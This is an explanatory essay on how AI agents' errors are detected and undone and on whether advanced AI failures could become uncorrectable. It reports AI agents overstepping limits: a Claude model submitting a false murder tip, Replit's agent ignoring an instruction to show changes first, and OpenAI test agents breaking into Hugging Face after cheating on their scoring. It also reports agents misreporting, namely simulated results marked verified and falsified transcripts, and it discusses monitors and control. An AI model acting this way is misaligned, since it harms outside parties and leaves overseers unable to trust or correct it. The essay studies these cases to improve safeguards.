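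The second incident took much longer to discover. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them on October 7, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

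The spam label prevented most of the possible harm. If a detective had followed up the tip, the police could have discarded it later but couldn't have recovered the detective's time. A delay of 81 days can also make a restorable error permanent, because a company that keeps backups for 30 days could no longer restore a deleted record.

### Why models miss their own mistakes

Correcting an agent takes the fewest resources when the agent checks its own work. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into the abilities to detect an error, locate it, and fix it. A model that lacks any one of these will leave the error in place.

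Chen and colleagues report in their survey that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve models' reasoning and can make it worse, because a model asked to reconsider may replace a right answer with a wrong one. They also report that, in the decomposition study, GPT-3.5 initially solved 66% of the problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest of the three models tested initially solved 94% but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. The study's proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix.

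Stronger models still end up with fewer errors. Out of 100 problems, GPT-3.5 would get 34 wrong and correct about nine, leaving 25, while the strongest model would get six wrong and correct one, leaving five. The result suggests that self-correction may not improve automatically as models get better, although a model that is right 94% of the time provides few errors to study.

Models correct a mistake more often when it appears to come from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in its input. The average "blind spot", roughly the share of errors that models could correct in the input but missed in their own output, was 64.5%. Models also used many more words that signal a correction when the error was in the input. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after a model's own error prompted more corrections, so the models could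 sometimes correct themselves but often didn't. The models tested had no separate reasoning stage, and training on examples of self-correction may reduce the problem.

One possible remedy is to have a model review its work in a new session, where the work looks like someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this as a way to avoid the blind spot, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A new session also removes the record of earlier mistakes, since seeing that record can lead a model to make more. But the reviewer is still the same model, so it will probably share any misunderstanding that caused the error.

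*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of tool use, with a stronger model as the judge. About 84% of runs contained an error. The agent later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, but it corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs with errors. On the harder test, which involves conversations with a simulated customer, it corrected every error in only 3.4% of the runs with errors.

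Li and Cai then trained the model to recover. They returned failed runs to a saved point, added a hint from a stronger model about what had gone wrong, and let the agent continue. They removed the hint during training so that the agent would learn to recover without it. The average task score rose from 39.6 to 45.4, but the share of wrong steps that the agent corrected was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of the improvement probably came from the agent making fewer errors.

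In their example of a successful correction, a user wanted a spending limit worth 20,000 Chinese yuan on a dollar account. The agent requested a currency conversion and, at the same time, set the limit to 20,000 dollars. The conversion tool returned 2,857.14, and the agent corrected the limit on its next step. Program tests and error messages can provide similar outside evidence, and Chen and colleagues find that correction works better when it relies on such evidence.

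### Voting on a million steps

Another approach corrects each step before the next one begins. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called MAKER and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move is enough to miss it.

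MAKER handles each move as a separate task:

1. A new call to the model supplies the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The software discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format.
3. It repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning answer becomes the starting point for the next move.

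Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one possible wrong answer. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, swapping the two answers gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The winning side has k more votes in each, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

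pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and the chance of an error-free run is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. With p = 0.99:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of an error-free run | Average number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.2 million |
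| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

Increasing the lead from three to four raises the cost by about a third and nearly triples the chance of success. In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If the model is right only 40% of the time at some position, requiring a four-vote lead reduces the chance of a correct move to about 16%, and requiring a larger lead reduces it further. Such a position may not show up in the average error rate. In the MAKER run, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Discarding long or badly formatted answers helped because answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and errors in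 long or badly formatted answers tended to occur on the same moves.

The steps must also be small enough to compare and check. Meyerson and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, complete answers would so rarely be correct that the run would cost more than 10,000 times as much. Many real tasks don't divide into steps that are so easy to compare. Two good emails can have no sentence in common, so counting exact matches would not identify a winner.

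The model also received a correct strategy at the start. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle, which they chose to test how reliably a model carries out instructions. If the plan is wrong, voting on each step will make the model carry out the wrong plan very reliably. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the model also had to decide how to split up the task. Shared errors are a serious obstacle for less mechanical work, since repeated attempts at the same METR task usually all succeeded or all failed.

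### Checkpoints and rollback

Voting takes place before an action, so it can't help once a wrong action has gone through. For that, an agent needs a saved state to return to. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that provides one:

1. Before each decision by the model, the software saves a checkpoint. It contains the model's context (the instructions, earlier outputs and tool results that the model receives) and the state of the files in the agent's workspace.
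2. When the agent can't make further progress, it can request a rewind. It receives a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each one.
3. It selects a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which approach failed.
4. The software restores the files and the context to that point. It takes the earlier outputs from the log and doesn't run the commands again.
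5. It adds the note to the restored context, and the agent continues from there.

In one test, the agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images, produce a catalogue of image files and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. An agent that could only carry on created new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs each time and failed in all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, noted the wrong setting and completed the task.

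Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4, including versions of AgentRewind with one part removed.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
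| Restore the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restore the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restore both, but keep no notes | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context did worse than not rewinding. Suppose an agent renames a file at step 40 and then returns to step 30. If the software restores only the context, the agent has no record of the renaming, so it looks for the file under its old name and can't find it. If the software restores only the files, the agent still has a record of the renaming, so it looks for the file under the new name, which no longer exists. In both cases, the rollback creates a new error because the agent's record doesn't match its environment. Replit's rollback also appears to restore the context and the environment together, since a description quoted by The Stack covers both database changes and the AI's conversation.

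The overall improvement is large, but the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The difference between 62.2% and 65.9% is only three tasks, and in the main comparison, about a quarter of the combinations of task, model and method had outcomes that varied across the three runs. MettleBench also suits this method because many of its tasks involve commands whose effects the same tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate by less, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both tests, the agent received reliable feedback that something was wrong, which an agent on a real job may not get.

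AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace. It can't reverse a network request or a change in an outside service, so it doesn't help with final actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a rollback can even cause an agent to repeat an outside action, such as a payment, because its record no longer shows the first one. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a key to each request so that the receiving system can ignore duplicates. But an agent writes the request again from scratch, and the new version may not match the old key. A rollback therefore has to preserve the list of completed outside actions.

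### Where errors enter and which safeguards reach them

Rollback also requires detecting the error and choosing the right point to return to. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published a study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. They had a Claude model read each run in full and record where the error began, how it spread and which safeguards could have stopped it.

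In the runs that allowed this measurement, the error typically began about 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on anyway. One checking agent noted that some distances were simulated but still reported the results as verified. Agents often responded to signs of trouble by changing their next action while keeping the false belief that had caused the trouble, and no response completely removed the error.

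Several safeguards could have reached the same error, so the shares in the table overlap.

| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when progress stalls | 40% |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% |
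| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it unless it also received new information. This fits the AgentRewind results, where rewinding without notes did much worse than rewinding with them.

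These figures help in deciding what to test next, but they don't show how well the safeguards would work. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any task with a safeguard. They studied only failures, so they couldn't measure how often a judge would interrupt a run that was going well. No person systematically checked the sample. Some runs already had a human label for where the error began, and the model's label was within one step of it in 59% of those runs. None of the runs harmed an outside system, so the study provides no evidence about final actions.

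Wang and colleagues describe a separate case that involves other people. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the waiting, but the account would still have had the wrong name and the message would still have gone to the wrong person.

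### A proposed measure of recoverability

Most of these studies report how many tasks an agent completes, which mixes its ability to avoid errors with its ability to recover from them. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose to measure recovery after failed tool calls as

regret = expected loss with the agent's recovery method − expected loss with the best possible method

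The loss counts unresolved tool failures and the cost of the text the model processes, with less weight on later steps. Nobody knows the best possible method, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu estimate regret from two things that are easier to measure:

efficiency = share of tasks completed / (1 + 0.5 × cost)

estimated regret = 10 × (1 − efficiency)

Cost is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor of 10 comes from weighting each step at 0.9 times the one before. The best recovery method in the tests completed 94.7% of tasks with an efficiency of 0.814, which gives an estimated regret of 1.86. The observed regret was 1.87. Without a recovery method, the estimated regret was 6.88 and the observed regret was 7.17.

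The close match is less convincing than it looks. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu calculated the observed regret by comparing each method with the best one they had tested. The best method should therefore have a regret of zero, but the lowest reported value is 1.87. They acknowledge that using the same reference for all methods could explain part of the match, and that they tested only models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The result needs an independent test before anyone treats it as a law.

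Even if the formula is accurate, it covers only some of the errors that matter. It assumes that tool failures follow a stable pattern and that recovery attempts don't permanently change the system. It also limits the loss from any one step, so deleting the only copy of a database could count about as much as a failed search. This makes it most useful for comparing how well agents handle broken tools. For safety, developers should separately report how often an agent takes wrong actions that can't be undone, since a high recovery rate on other actions can't make up for them.

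### Asking a person before a final action

If an action can't be undone, the remaining safeguard is to check it first. Many systems can pause an agent until a person approves its next step, but the software has to enforce the pause. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to show all proposed changes before making them, but the agent ignored the instruction, according to SFist (2025). Anthropic calls a similar pattern "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In an incident separate from the Philadelphia tip, a Claude model should have stopped before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them. A more reliable design withholds the password or network access an action needs until someone approves the action.

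Approval takes time, and asking for it too often makes it less effective. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 100 minutes, which may be longer than doing the job by hand. If only three of the actions are final, reviewing just those takes a minute and a half. If p is the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer notices, H the harm and c the cost of the review, approval is worthwhile when

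p × d × H > c

If an agent's action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each review costs one dollar, requiring approval is worthwhile when an error would cause more than $1,250 of harm. Most file edits fall below that threshold, but a large payment or a message to all of a company's customers would exceed it. The share of errors that reviewers catch can fall, however, because a person who has approved hundreds of correct actions is likely to pay less attention to the next one, as happened with the safety operator in Tempe.

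Automated review saves people time but has its own drawbacks. Zhuang and colleagues tested a second model that reviewed every action an agent tried to take and blocked those it classified as unsafe. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed markedly fewer tasks than without the review, while with a smaller model the review made little difference. The results suggest that reviewing every action can block a lot of useful work, but the tests didn't measure how much harm the review prevented.

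It can also be hard to tell which actions are final. The click that submits a search looks much like the click that submits a tip about a murder. An agent that misunderstands a page may misjudge whether its action can be undone, as Replit's agent did with the rollback. The software should therefore decide whether an action is final based on which systems it can affect, and treat anything sent to an outside system as final unless someone has established that it can be undone. The reviewer also needs to see the exact message, recipient or database command, because the agent's summary may contain the same mistake as the action.

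For some actions, a delay is less of a burden than requiring approval. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives a monitor or the user time to check them and cancel any that are wrong. But a delay helps only if someone is looking for errors during that time. A ten-minute delay would not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, but blocking form submissions to outside websites during the test would have.

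## Whether failures of advanced AI could be beyond correction

Requiring an AI agent to get approval before irreversible actions works only while people control the passwords, networks and computers it needs. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could take that control from people, so that nobody could correct its first serious failure. Others expect failures to stay small enough to learn from. The two groups disagree about how such systems learn and how much damage a society can withstand.

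### The one-attempt argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Developers train and test a system where it can't do great harm, because any other test would be too dangerous. The conditions in which it could do great harm are therefore different, which is a distribution shift. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, argues that a powerful system in a dangerous setting will inevitably face problems unlike those in its training.
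2. The system has learned something wrong that made no difference in training, and the error appears only in the new conditions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated errors of this kind in simple games.
3. Nobody can correct the error afterwards, because the harm is too great or because the system prevents it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a highly advanced system might stop its operators from shutting it down.

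Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that people must succeed on the "first critical try". In the text published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he grants that people could solve every problem he lists if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view in a later book, arguing that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

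A try is "critical" only if failure could not be corrected. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* applies the term to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Developers may have had years of practice with weaker systems by then. Even if they prevent any single system from becoming that powerful, they might still come to depend on many systems that could together kill or disempower everyone.

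Lessons from practice help only if they still apply in new conditions. If a system passes a thousand tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only in conditions like those of the tests. Similarly, once a cloned driving policy makes its first mistake, the error rate measured on the expert's route no longer applies.

### Learning the wrong goal

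The argument relies on an error called goal misgeneralisation. A system trained to pursue one goal learns a different one that earned the same rewards in training, and keeps its skills when the two goals come apart. Langosco and colleagues call the goal that the designers rewarded the intended objective, and the one the system appears to pursue the behavioural objective. Their formal definition has two conditions, which must hold on average in the new conditions:

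the system earns little of the intended reward, and

P(its actions | it is pursuing some goal) > P(its actions | it has no goal)

An agent that walks into walls would meet the first condition but not the second.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually went past it and carried on skilfully to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. The agent had not learned to ignore the coin completely, because it missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if it couldn't see it.

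The levels varied a great deal in layout, but that variety did not separate the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. But a small change isn't always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, it kept heading for the top right corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over a fairly large area around that corner.

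Designers can make such a change only if they have anticipated the wrong goal an agent might learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a more general remedy, which is to train the agent to minimise its largest expected regret, the gap between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned. Standard training maximises the average reward, so if the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1% of its average reward. The agent's regret in that level can be the full 10 points, so minimising the largest expected regret requires reducing it.

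The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training comes close to the highest average reward, but not when it comes close to the lowest worst-case regret. In simple grid-world games, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy they were designed to find. The methods also need a training environment that can produce situations in which the intended and learned goals lead to different behaviour. For a system that could take over, those situations would have to be simulated, and a very capable system might recognise the simulation.

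Better prediction nearly always helps a car avoid a pedestrian, but it may not help with advanced AI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is worth achieving. If its model of what is worth achieving is biased, improving its model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

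The CoinRun experiment is good evidence that a system can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. But the researchers found the error as soon as they moved the coin, so the experiment is not evidence that such an error would stay hidden until it was too late to correct. The argument holds only if a wrong goal can go undetected in every test developers can safely run, and no experiment with a harmless game can show how likely that is.

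### Losing control one decision at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route to an irreversible failure, which requires neither a sudden takeover nor AI systems that seek power. People influence governments and markets by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because states depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies depend on them as workers and as customers who spend their wages. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

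If AI systems do most of this work, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if each system does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of states funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens.

This process can be hard to reverse even if each decision in it is reversible. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can gain 1 unit by handing its decisions to AI, and each handover causes the whole group to lose 2 units in influence, shared equally. A company that delegates gains 1 and loses only 0.002 from its own handover. If all of them delegate, each gains 1 and loses 2. A company that then reverses its own decision gives up 1 and recovers only 0.002, whatever the others do. Companies benefit from reversing only if more than 500 agree to do it together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes a compounding build-up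 of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational.

Attempts to correct the problem can move it elsewhere. A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also spend some of those profits to influence policy and public opinion.

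Kulveit and colleagues call the possible result "effectively irreversible", a much stronger claim than that people would lose influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of restoring it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, suggests how individual habits might contribute. Teams of people and AI could displace people working alone if they are more efficient, even if their work departs from what people value. The study distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so evidence of the first isn't evidence of the second.

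Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual catastrophe include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that could stop the decline. Society in these scenarios puts up no serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against unwelcome changes, and Jedlička expects conflict over AI to redirect or even reverse some of the changes it brings.

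This objection is a strong reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect that people could always recover, because much of their power to resist comes from their work. A strike has little effect on a company that no longer needs the strikers. Opposition is therefore likely to work best early, when the harm is also hardest to see. A society could leave the recoverable set (the states from which some course of action still avoids serious harm) without anyone noticing at the time.

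### Small failures, resilience and slow adoption

One reply to the one-attempt argument is that failures usually appear first in small, correctable forms. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* answers that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single point of no return. It adds that the book discusses reactors and spacecraft that had accidents but not the many that worked.

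Some hard projects succeed at the first attempt, as Apollo 11 did in landing on the Moon after earlier missions had rehearsed nearly everything else. Defenders of the one-attempt argument reply that an advanced AI, unlike a spacecraft, might recognise a rehearsal and behave differently during it. They add that developers who progress gradually and fix many small failures still have to predict how a system will behave once it could cause a failure people wouldn't survive.

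Developers may not need to get everything right if they can catch what goes wrong. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them correct course after building or deploying a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from theirs. This is more achievable than preventing every error, but it depends on safeguards that don't fail together and that the model can't disable.

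In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, with model alignment as only one part. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argues that adoption in safety-critical uses lags decades behind invention. If so, there is time to find errors in a system before much depends on it.

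Kapoor and colleagues concede a good deal to those who worry more:

- They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available.
- They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want tests that give early warning of it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had produced.
- They accept that existing institutions need serious reform, and that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time.
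- They call resilience the most neglected defence today.

The last concession matters most, because society has not yet built most of this defence and so cannot rely on it. Slow adoption also protects against only some failures. It limits the harm from a flawed medical system that few hospitals use, but not the harm from a model that escapes while its developer is testing it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

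In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The tests measured how well agents could exploit software flaws and ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have.

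METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. One agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. Others refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

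Many of the agents kept going because of a wrong prediction. Most already had an answer that would have passed, though they had obtained it by cheating. They expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and took credentials for internal services. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that checks found its published software clean. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.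 According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had identified no other activity of comparable severity by July 29.

Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that data may have left the system even though investigators found no bulk extraction in the logs they reviewed. Some of the harm was also irreversible, because agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and deleting the copy can't take the data back from anyone who has already read it.

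Containment depended partly on luck. METR found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, but does not know why they ended. An internal OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and gaining internet access in late May, but the company's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19. In early July, security staff rebuilt a service the agents had overloaded, which happened to wipe the message board. The staff did not understand the board's significance and allowed the tests to resume, and by July 8 the agents had set up another.

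OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI later applied its current system to the records and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the system using lessons from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of failure. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

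Learning from a failure also requires reliable records. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

The break-in fits the first two steps of the one-attempt argument fairly well. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because training agents to work in teams affected how they behaved when they were supposed to work alone. The error had appeared during training, but the people who saw it did not recognise how serious it was. The incident supports the last step much less, because people stopped the agents, repaired the systems and changed how they test models. The agents were acting to get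 a better score and showed no sign of a lasting plan to prevent correction, although the falsified transcripts show that a system's conduct can make correction harder.

The incident also gives the replies mixed support. It was a warning from a failure that people survived, which fits the first reply, but earlier and smaller warnings had not prevented it. Hugging Face's response is a good example of resilience, because its staff detected the intrusion and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had to use a model with downloadable weights because safety restrictions on commercial models blocked the work. Slow adoption gave no protection, because the main model involved had never been released.

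### Why irreversibility raises the value of waiting

Deploying a system is one way to learn about failures that the developer can correct, but it reveals irreversible failures too late. When a failure could be irreversible, testing before deployment has an extra benefit, because it provides information while the developer can still decide not to deploy.

Suppose a successful deployment gains 10 units, a failed one loses 100, and the chance of failure is 5%. A test uses 2 units, catches 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm. If the developer doesn't deploy when the test finds a failure, the chance of a failed deployment falls to 1%.

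| | Failure costs 100 | Failure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.0 |
| Test first | 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 2 = 6.5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 − 2 = 7.4 |

Testing first is better when a failure does 100 units of harm, and deploying at once is better when it does 10. The same error could do either amount. Suppose it does 10 units of harm a month for ten months, unless the system is switched off. The total is 10 if the developer can switch the system off after the first month, and 100 if nobody can. Losing the ability to correct the failure therefore changes the best decision, even though the chance of failure is the same.

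The rule for asking a person to approve an agent's action, p × d × H > c, applies here too, with d as the share of failures the test catches and c as the cost of testing. With these numbers, testing is worthwhile when a failure costs more than 50. If a failure costs more than 750, even testing before deployment has a negative expected value, and the developer should not deploy the system without a better test.

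The weakest assumption is that the test catches 80% of failures. If the loss from a failure is 100, a test that catches fewer than 40% of failures isn't worth running. The one-attempt argument implies that tests may miss the failures that matter most. In that case, waiting is useful only if developers use the time to improve the next test, for example by studying smaller models or finding out why an earlier failure happened.

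Waiting also does harm, which should be counted in c. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and every month of delay in such a case means avoidable injuries. If a rival will deploy a similar system without testing it, a developer that waits suffers the losses from delay but may not prevent the harm. Agreements between developers, or rules that apply to all of them, would make waiting more effective.

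In late August, after the break-in, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested safeguards and looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. A pause is harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, because there is no single deployment to delay. The nearest equivalent is to keep the process reversible, for example by making sure that an organisation still has people with the skills and authority to take back the work it has given to AI.
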